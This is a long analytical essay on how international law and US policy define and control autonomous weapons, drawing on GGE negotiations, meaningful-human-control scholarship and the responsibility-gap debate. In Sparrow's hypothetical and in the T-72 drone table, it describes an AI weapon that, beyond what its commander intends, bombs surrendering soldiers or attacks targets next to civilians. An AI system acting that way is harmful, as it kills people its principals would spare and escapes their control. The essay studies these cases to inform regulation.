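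By the same analysis, Norway's third example looks doubtful. An attack on any other soldier would be a mistake, so a person has selected A, B and C. On Norway's reading, one drone sent after all three men would be an autonomous weapon, but three drones sent after one man each would not be. In den Bosch's later statement requires only that the personnel determined the grouping themselves, and a list of three people seems to meet that requirement.

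His own example has a weakness as well. A brigade is a formation that a commander can identify by name, so she might order a drone to attack "the tanks of the 4th Brigade", perhaps ninety vehicles scattered over the same 20 square kilometres. But the drone cannot identify a tank's brigade from its camera images, and its software may contain only the shape of a T-72. In that case, it would be just as likely to attack a tank of the 5th Brigade. Her order specifies particular tanks, like the one about the convoy, but the drone would be carrying out the third order. The test is therefore of little use unless a lawyer applies it to the description that the weapon uses, which is its target profile together with its limits of place and time.

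### Whether a person must also fix the moment

Brazil's delegate raised a further problem on 31 August. He said the second sentence should exclude the fire-and-forget missiles that armies have had for decades, but that these fly for a short time, so crews have a fair idea of the situation when they arrive. A munition that can search for one particular target for hours or days may find it after the circumstances have changed substantially. He therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". In den Bosch's next version contained a narrower phrase, "and the moment of engagement". Britain suggested the "circumstances" of engagement instead, and the United States the "timing of attack".

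Israel's delegate wanted to delete the addition. She said on 1 September that the essential question was who determines the target, and that a person who has determined it has already made the critical judgment, no matter when the weapon carries it out. Norway's delegate agreed with Brazil that choosing a target should not be enough to exclude a weapon. She accepted Britain's point that the precise moment can be hard to determine in advance, and supported the word "circumstances".

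Singapore's delegate objected to combining that word with "determines", because a state can set limits on a mission but cannot control the weather or the enemy's actions. He proposed that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", which South Korea supported. Brazil's delegate replied that this would defeat the purpose of the condition, which he saw as preventing states from excluding a weapon when its operators had no idea what the circumstances of the attack would be.

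China's delegate pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. Nobody who lays one can determine when it will go off, so a requirement to fix that moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. China wanted either to delete the reference to the moment or to make it something that people may take into account, depending on the context. The objection is weaker than it seems, because even a weapon outside the exclusion is covered by paragraph 25 only if it can identify, select and engage a target, which a simple contact mine cannot do. Belgium's delegate worried instead that the extra words might exclude more autonomous weapons, but adding a condition to an exclusion can only narrow it.

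The chair paused the debate that morning with the British and American versions still under consideration. In his statement for the record on 4 September, he explained "specific group" but did not mention the moment, timing or circumstances.

The two camps were answering different questions. Suppose an operator selects one enemy officer from a photograph and gives a drone three days to find him. On the first day he is alone in a car, but the drone finds him on the third, in a queue at a petrol station. Israel's delegate is right that the operator still selected him, since the passage of time does not change whom she meant. But she selected him without knowing about the queue, and the law of precautions depends on that kind of fact. If the exclusion has no condition about time or circumstances, the drone falls outside the characterisation, and any limits on duration and area that states later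 attach to the characterisation would not apply to the drone. General humanitarian law would still apply. Norway had said on the first morning that states could deal with such weapons better in the operative rules than in the definition. That seems right, but it works only if the definition covers them.

### Missiles, the Harpy and drones that lose their link

The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions. A pilot who fires it at a particular air-defence radar has selected the target, and on Sari's account the seeker only improves the aim. Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The United States told the GGE that crews generally fire them when they expect the weapon to find the intended target. That expectation is reasonable for a warship alone at sea, but if a freighter of similar size is nearby, the seeker may lock on to the freighter instead. Sari adds that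 a missile moves towards the autonomous category if its crew widens the search so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class of targets. The same type of missile can therefore count as autonomous or not, depending on where and how a crew fires it.

The Harpy is an easier case. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles while it searches and then dives into its target. Israel Aerospace Industries built it to destroy air-defence radars, and it can search for about two and a half hours. When it detects a radar signal, it compares the signal with a stored library of hostile ones and attacks if it finds a match. The manufacturer says it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The crew doesn't need to know where any radar is before launch. This is the third order with a radar in place of the tank, so the first sentence of 25(a) applies and the Harpy is autonomous.

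It is less clear whether a Harpy is excluded when a crew sends it after one radar that they have already located, in an area with no others. The second sentence excludes a system when people determine the specific target, which suggests that the answer can change from one mission to the next. Yet the chair said that what matters is what a system can do, and the Harpy has the same capabilities on every mission. He asked delegations to read the two sentences "together and consistently" but did not say which prevails here. An official deciding which weapons to regulate before anyone uses them would need the answer to depend on the machine, though a commander might reasonably want it to depend on the mission.

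Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance, raises the same difficulty. In normal use, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer says the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. A change of settings could therefore shift the final selection of a target from the pilot to the bomb.

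The hard cases in Ukraine involve much smaller and cheaper weapons. Jamming often cuts the radio link to an attack drone in the last few hundred metres, so both sides have used drones that can finish the attack by themselves. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks it in the camera image, and the drone continues towards it after the pilot loses the picture. If the software keeps tracking the same vehicle, this is the first order, because a person selected the target and the software only took over the steering.

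Then the vehicle drives behind a row of trees and the software loses it. The drone might abandon the attack, look for the same vehicle on the other side, or lock on to the nearest thing that resembles a vehicle. In the last case the machine has made a new selection, and the pilot's mark no longer determines what the drone will hit. Software that stores only the general appearance of a truck cannot distinguish the marked truck from another of the same model, so a drone searching for the marked truck can select a different one without anyone having planned it. Turkey's delegate asked on 1 September that systems keep enough autonomy to complete their missions when communications are degraded. Depending on the drone, completing the mission could mean hitting the truck the pilot marked or finding any truck.

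Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian strike drone, could search for and select targets on its own. If so, it meets the capability test, although the report doesn't show how often Russian units have let it do so. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE on 31 August 2026 that reports of battlefield use and testing of autonomous weapons were rising and included systems that could detect and kill people autonomously, but it named no weapons or places. There is better evidence for tracking software that finishes a pilot's attack than for independent search, but that software is also the kind that the second sentence of 25(a) is most likely to exclude.

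### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

Sari argues that the duty to verify targets applies to the particular object, not its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't help if the object in front of the sensor is a lorry. He divides verification into collecting information about the object, judging how reliable that information is, classifying the object under the law, and "individuation", which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker classified.

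A commander who gives the third order can decide in advance that the enemy's T-72s are lawful targets. She can't single out a particular tank, because there isn't one to confirm yet. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete the duty when she activates the drone, and that the machine must perform the rest. She can't assess proportionality at that point either, since the harm to civilians depends on where the tank turns out to be.

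How much of the target selection the machine does depends on the weapon. The Harpy does little, because the hostile signal it detects is also the feature that defines the class of targets its operator approved. A weapon like the SPICE-250 does more, because it compares camera images with learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. It could match an old T-72 displayed outside a museum, which has the right shape but is not a lawful target.

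The weapon also needs a threshold for how good a match must be, but the law doesn't set a number. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France's requires "reasonable certainty", and Britain's gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial". An engineer could read the Norwegian standard as anything above 50 per cent but would have to guess at the other two. A 90 per cent match to the shape of a tank also doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the tank is a lawful target.

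The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments themselves. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make them at activation, for every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is operating. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, area and duration to make this possible. Sari replies that if only people may verify targets, and nobody can single out a target that the machine has yet to find, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. He would drop the premise that only people may verify targets. The duty falls on people, but in his view nothing in Additional Protocol I prevents them from using a machine to carry out parts of it, provided that the machine does so well enough.

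He sees three ways to handle proportionality. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which takes time. Engineers could automate the assessment, which he thinks is beyond current systems. Or they could program the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which would make it much less useful.

Sari's argument against the ICRC depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each engagement of a particular person or object as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. On that view, the commander can verify a general claim that anything matching the profile in this area during this half hour will be a military objective. She may have good grounds for that claim in an empty desert, but almost certainly not in a town. Sari's own reading partly supports the ICRC here, because he accepts that the duty is to do what is feasible, not to guarantee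 a result. But identifying the individual tank is infeasible only because she chose a weapon that doesn't let her check the target after activation. Sari accepts a limit of this kind, since he holds that people must verify the target themselves if they could do so with more confidence than the machine, unless the delay would lose too much of the military advantage.

In practice the two positions might permit many of the same attacks. Both could allow a Harpy over a battlefield far from civilians, and both would make the third order very hard to justify in a town. They differ over the tank that arrived at 14:20. In the ICRC's view, the commander assessed it in advance as one of the things that might turn up, while in Sari's view the commander assessed only the description and the drone selected the tank.

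## What "meaningful human control" requires

The commander chose the type of target, the area and the half-hour window, and the drone hunting for T-72s selected which tank to hit. She may still have controlled the strike, because people can control a process without choosing every step in it, as a driver controls an automatic car without choosing the gears. Meaningful human control is the best-known attempt to define when a person has this kind of control over a weapon.

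### From a promise in Parliament to four elements

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument with the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine, however, had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. According to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the minister's promise needed much more detail. Someone always sets some of a mission's parameters, so if that were enough, every weapon would count as under human control.

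The organisation listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects, the mission's aims and the reason for targeting a particular object. An operator must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks", but others soon dropped those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three things people might mean to control: the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. For example, the crew of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode controls the system, since it can switch the gun off, but not the critical functions. Whether the crew controls individual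 attacks depends on whether firing at each incoming missile counts as a separate attack or the whole watch counts as one.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) derived the standard from two premises, which also appear in a companion paper, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" marks a threshold somewhere above that person's level of involvement.

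The 2016 version has four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- People exercise timely judgment and can intervene in time.
- Accountability extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the system and those who supply the information.

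The weapon itself and the power to intervene were new since 2013. Article 36 also explained that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer search makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control, though a wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a few streets. In the commander's half-hour search, two of the five tanks arrived after launch. If tanks kept arriving at that rate, an eight-hour search would add about thirty that nobody had seen when she made her decision.

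She could describe the whole eight hours as a single attack, which was Article 36's main legal worry. IHL requires human judgment about each attack, and one attack may include several targets. But if armed forces stretched the word "attack" to cover a month of hunting for targets across a province, a commander could make one judgment for the whole month and still technically comply. Article 36 wanted states to recognise a requirement of meaningful control partly to prevent such broad readings of "attack".

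### Too vague or too strict

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at an American defence think tank, took the idea seriously but doubted the wording. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" or, worse, lead to flawed policy. The United States has never adopted the phrase and prefers its own standard of human judgment.

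Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be as vague as "meaningful" until states specified what control they meant. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity", because it let governments talk without first settling the difference between autonomous and automatic weapons. They still thought the phrase needed more precise content.

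IHL also relies on vague words like "excessive" and "feasible", so vagueness alone can't disqualify a legal standard. But military lawyers have had decades to work out how those words apply, while "meaningful" has no such history. This argument works for a slogan that opens a negotiation, but much less well for a treaty that doesn't say what the word requires. Human Rights Watch acknowledged to the GGE's chair in January 2026 that the substance mattered more than the term. It wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and the return of a deleted passage requiring systems' effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

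The opposite complaint is that the standard rules out weapons that armies have long used. It applies best to a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, which demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled once launched. If people have hardly ever had this kind of control in war, lacking it can't be what makes autonomous weapons new.

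They started instead from weapons in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. A hypothetical person in a closed room must press a button that fires a weapon somewhere whenever a light bulb comes on. Both people press a button because of a machine, but only the pilot knows what the missile does, what the target probably is and what is happening around it, and can decide against firing.

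Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what is necessary for operators to control the weapon effectively. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that an operator be able to stop a weapon after launch, and they treat accountability as a result of the first two components, not as a separate one.

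This answers the objection about catapults. Article 36's 2016 elements largely answer it too, since they call for the ability to intervene mainly in systems that operate for a long time. But Horowitz and Scharre assume that people have adequate control over any weapon that armies use without controversy. Long use is weak evidence of adequate control, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

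Their second component also leaves the hardest question to existing law. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether the commander knows enough at launch to make the tank hunt lawful, and a test of whether she has enough information to act lawfully can't settle that disagreement. The two analysts noted, without taking a side, that some people treat meaningful control as a way to make sure that forces comply with existing law, while others treat it as an extra requirement that a weapon could fail even if it broke no other rule.

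### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, thought the debate lacked an account of control itself. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they borrowed one from the literature on free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, said that responsibility depends on "guidance control", which has two conditions.

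The process that produces the action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to go out, because the phobia doesn't respond to reasons. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out behaviour that comes from brainwashing or manipulation.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's head. The Delft philosophers extended the idea to equipment. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone, its software and its operators are all part of the process by which she acts, and both conditions apply to the whole process.

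They called the first condition tracking, after Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be the system that a soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were false, M would not indicate that children are present.
- If P were true, M would indicate that they are.

Both are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. One image classifier learned to detect snow because most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background. It seemed to separate wolves from huskies well, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

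In the Delft account, a weapon must track reasons as well as facts. It must be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. The drone from the T-72 hunt can illustrate this if we assume it recognises tanks only by shape.

| What the drone finds | What the commander would want | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
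| A crewed enemy T-72 | Attack | Attacks |
| A tractor | No attack | Flies on |
| An old T-72 outside a museum | No attack | Attacks |
| An enemy T-72 next to a full bus | No attack | Attacks |
| An enemy T-72 whose crew is surrendering | No attack | Attacks |

On a test range with only tanks and tractors, the drone would seem to follow her reasons perfectly. The other rows show that it responds to a shape that usually matches those reasons. Engineers could improve the drone, or she could send it somewhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second solution, giving the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Sending the drone to a desert without museums or bus routes would prevent two of the failures, but not the last one, since a crew can surrender anywhere. The philosophers require a system to respond correctly often enough for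 its purpose, and leave others to set the threshold.

The other condition, tracing, concerns the people who design or deploy the weapon. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Responsibility for a weapon's action can likewise go back to someone who designed or deployed it. At least one such person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame that person for those effects.

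### Control without an operator, and an operator without control

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. The military lawyer Mark Roorda had argued that a weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, if commanders followed a targeting procedure like NATO's when they deployed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control need not be close to the weapon's effects in time or space. But they doubt that following a procedure guarantees the necessary understanding. A general would have to know, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with IHL in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They conclude that the robots of 2018 could not carry out an unsupervised attack in an unstructured environment under meaningful human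 control, though future weapons might meet both conditions.

The person with the light bulb fails in the opposite way. If the target turned out to be a school, neither the bulb nor the person would react, and the person doesn't know what the button does. But suppose engineers had built the device so that the bulb lit only when an attack was justified, and one of them fully understood it and accepted responsibility. Both conditions would then be met through the engineer. On this account, the person at the button makes no difference in either case.

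A weapon used to commit a war crime can also meet the conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the law and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon's behavior matches her intentions and reasons, and a court would know whom to blame. They conclude that meaningful control is necessary for acceptable use but doesn't guarantee it.

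In this case, "relevant" reasons could mean either the reasons the commander actually has, which her weapon tracks, or the reasons she ought to have, which it doesn't. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the framework, and a lawmaker would have to resolve this one before using the framework. The first reading helps a prosecutor find the culprit, but only the second would keep the weapon off the battlefield.

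In the most worrying case, nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know exactly what the weapon can't do, but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. The weapon fails the tracing condition because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use, even though everyone involved might honestly say that humans were in control.

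### Four properties that designers can check

A group of engineers, designers and philosophers later proposed four properties intended to turn tracking and tracing into something people could build. They used automated cars and hiring software as examples.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself, and the group proposed also specifying the circumstances in which it should. For the drone, the domain might exclude any area with a museum. The people and the machine should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits, so that a driver doesn't believe the car is steering while its software treats the driver as in charge.

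The third property concerns the balance of power between people and machines. In the group's scheme, ability must be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. A manager who signs a list of candidates recommended by software without examining their cases has the authority to reject them but little ability to do so well. Making that manager responsible for every bad choice breaks the rule.

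Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to human decisions in both directions. People who make a morally significant decision should know that they are responsible for what the machine does as a result, and investigators should have records that let them trace a bad outcome back to the decisions behind it. The group acknowledged that this goes beyond the original tracing condition, which could be met even if no one could prove that a responsible person existed.

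An inspector could check some of this by reading the domain specification, questioning operators about the weapon's limits and examining the logs. But the group considered all four properties necessary without claiming that they were sufficient together. It also considered each a matter of degree and set no threshold for any of them, so two inspectors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the weapon passes.

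The requirement that users understand their weapons has advanced furthest in the Geneva talks. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) asked states to require that users have a "sufficient functional understanding" of their systems and of the places where they use them. By March 2026 the draft included measures to that end, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed as a key component of meaningful human control. Concrete limits on targets, area and duration serve the same purpose.

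### The responsibility gap

Much of the interest in control comes from the fear that a machine could kill the wrong people and leave nobody to blame. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a choice.
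2. Manufacturers give operators this control by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that keeps learning during use changes its own rules, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can prove that the lift will perform well on average, but could not have foreseen that wait.

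The third premise fits few of the weapons that states have argued about. A Harpy doesn't learn from its attacks, and a recognition network frozen before deployment doesn't change either, though Matthias would add that nobody can read what it has learned. He also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. A driver who takes a bend much too fast is responsible for the risk, even without being able to predict a crash on that occasion. Similarly, a commander who knows that a drone hits the wrong object once in thirty attacks is responsible for deciding to run that risk, even though she couldn't have predicted which object it would hit.

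Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a case in which this answer is harder to give. An aircraft under the control of an advanced AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about who they are. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow then eliminates the suspects:

1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it. The enemy deserves at least that much respect, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
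2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have disclosed the risk, and a truly autonomous system can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and a machine that can't suffer can't undergo punishment.
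5. Nobody is responsible, so using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow's aircraft has far more agency than paragraph 25 requires. He says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He compares a merely unpredictable weapon to artillery, where the officer accepts the risk of a stray shell. His argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to the Harpy and the T-72 drone. It applies better to an AI agent that receives a broad order and works out how to carry it out. Even then, Sparrow allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible.

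Several replies dispute Sparrow's argument that the commander is not responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. Sparrow asks whether each person is responsible for the whole act, but an officer can be responsible for deploying the aircraft in the wrong place, and a general for approving it without proper tests. Some philosophers go further and argue that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. These replies work when several people each did something wrong, but not when everyone took reasonable care and the aircraft bombed the soldiers anyway.

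Criminal law has a narrower doctrine called command responsibility. A court can convict a commander over her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits badly here because a drone can't commit a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recounts Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that might fill the gap. The simplest route is to charge the commander with her own act. If she releases a weapon into a town knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, she has launched an indiscriminate attack, and nobody needs to discuss the weapon's choices.

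States can also be responsible when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. But there must still be a violation, and a strike that goes wrong despite every feasible precaution may not be one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL that an autonomous weapon causes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. A state would have to pay even if no court had found anyone guilty of a crime. She compared this with the way industrial accidents led courts to develop modern tort law.

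Whether Crootof's proposal closes the responsibility gap depends on which gap is meant. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which is people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. The proposal would compensate victims and give states a reason to buy safer weapons. But it wouldn't provide a person who made the decision and can explain it, which Sparrow thinks the dead soldiers' families are owed. States would also have to agree to the proposal, and those that resist binding rules on these weapons seem unlikely to volunteer to pay compensation.

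### Selecting without being answerable

Of the candidates Sparrow considers for responsibility, the Geneva drafts take a firm position only on the machine. The July 2024 text, which Article 36 reproduced with its comments, kept the 2019 rule that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and Stop Killer Robots noted that the rule was still in the draft in March 2026. The rule rests on the GGE's other 2019 conclusion that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines.

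Sparrow could accept this rule, since it is his fourth premise. The rule prevents a commander from defending herself by blaming the drone, but it doesn't establish that she or anyone else did something wrong.

Together with paragraph 25, the rule means that a machine can select a human being as a target but can never be answerable for doing so. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, rejects as incoherent the similar idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's own answer is the example of a child soldier, who chooses whom to shoot but is too young for others to hold fully responsible. That seems enough to show that people, at least, can make choices without being fully responsible for them.

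The law has an easier defence, because it never says that the machine makes a genuine decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The coin determines the result, but the person who tossed it can't blame it. A drone's software is much more discriminating than a coin, but "selects" can still mean only that the machine's processing determined which tank the warhead hit. Answerability is a separate matter of who must explain, pay or go to prison.

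Answerability doesn't depend on being human either. Article 36 quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law", but the law also addresses states, which have no minds of their own. States can pay compensation and change their conduct when others hold them to account. Lawmakers could declare a drone a legal person too, but it would have no money to pay compensation, and its owner could shift blame onto it.

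So the combination is coherent, but it puts a heavy burden on the people who deploy the machine. In Article 36's view, a machine only carries out a process that the commander anticipated when she judged the attack, and does not apply the law itself. If the machine then does something that nobody anticipated, and nobody was careless in failing to anticipate it, no one can lawfully be punished. This is already accepted in law when a well-made shell goes astray. Horowitz and Scharre point out that after one failure, an autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets. Every drone with the same software could also have the same fault, and each strike might look like an accident if investigated separately.

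## The United States standard of appropriate human judgment

The United States also puts the burden on the people who deploy the weapon, but its standard is human judgment rather than control. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate".

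This version took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. Tan described the update as pending in July, and it is uncertain whether the Pentagon has issued one since. Senators, officials and AI companies were arguing about the 2023 version for most of 2026.

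### Judgment without control

For an autonomous weapon, most of the human judgment comes before launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the standard concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, but it can then operate without anyone steering it or approving each shot.

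According to Tan, the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. The American delegation expanded on this in an August 2018 working paper for the GGE, which called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, some of which computers perform better than people.

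The 2018 paper also explained that the delegation preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button whenever the machine recommended a strike. Article 36 used nearly the same example to explain why control had to be "meaningful". Both sides think the operator contributes too little, so in this case they disagree only about whether to call what is missing "judgment" or "meaningful control".

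The two standards differ more over the commander who sends a drone to destroy any T-72 in 20 square kilometres. Under the American standard, she can finish exercising her judgment when she releases the drone at 14:00. Control, at least as Article 36 understands it, has to last until the drone strikes at 14:26. The American standard governs what happens after launch through the weapon's design, without requiring another decision from her. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.

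### Neither a ban nor a person in the loop

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who selects the targets before the weapon engages them, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, who had criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" with Paul Scharre in 2015, led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the policy directive. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements for such weapons and does not prohibit any particular one.

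The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision. The revised text doesn't include it either.

Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This is hard to find in the text, which lets officials approve an offensive autonomous weapon if it passes a review. Tan also knows of no reports that the United States has deployed one. It may well not have, though the Pentagon has not confirmed this. Congress has required the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so the committees should know whether either claim is true.

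### Which weapons need approval

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed vehicles. Other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, when engineers start turning a preliminary design into a product, and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operations. Four kinds of weapon can skip this senior review and go through the ordinary purchasing rules:

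- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

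A Phalanx gun fits the second exemption, but the requirement of human judgment still applies to it.

The first exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon rather than on what it can do. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must decide whether it attacks. If the military intends to use the drone only in this way, it can treat the drone as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.

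That would be a large loophole if a unit could switch modes during a war. The Department of Defense tried to close it in two ways. Purchasing officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval without getting that approval first. Both safeguards rely on the military to police itself, and neither helps much if the two modes differ only by a setting that a sergeant can change.

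The reviewers check mostly plans and designs at the first stage and evidence at the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real interface, doctrine and training have shown that the system allows for it |
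| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, someone monitors for changes, and programmers can correct faults quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

### A tank-hunting drone before the reviewers

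Suppose the US Army wants to develop the drone that searches for T-72s. The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, against targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 glossary, unlike the 2012 one, defines such a group as discrete, like a particular formation of tanks, and not "a particular model of tank". The T-72 is a model of tank, so the drone is autonomous when it searches for T-72s. Tan points out that the definition doesn't settle what a swarm may do if the formation it was sent to attack scatters before the swarm arrives.

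The drone isn't defending anything from an incoming attack, and its warhead is lethal, so the Army needs the three approvals.

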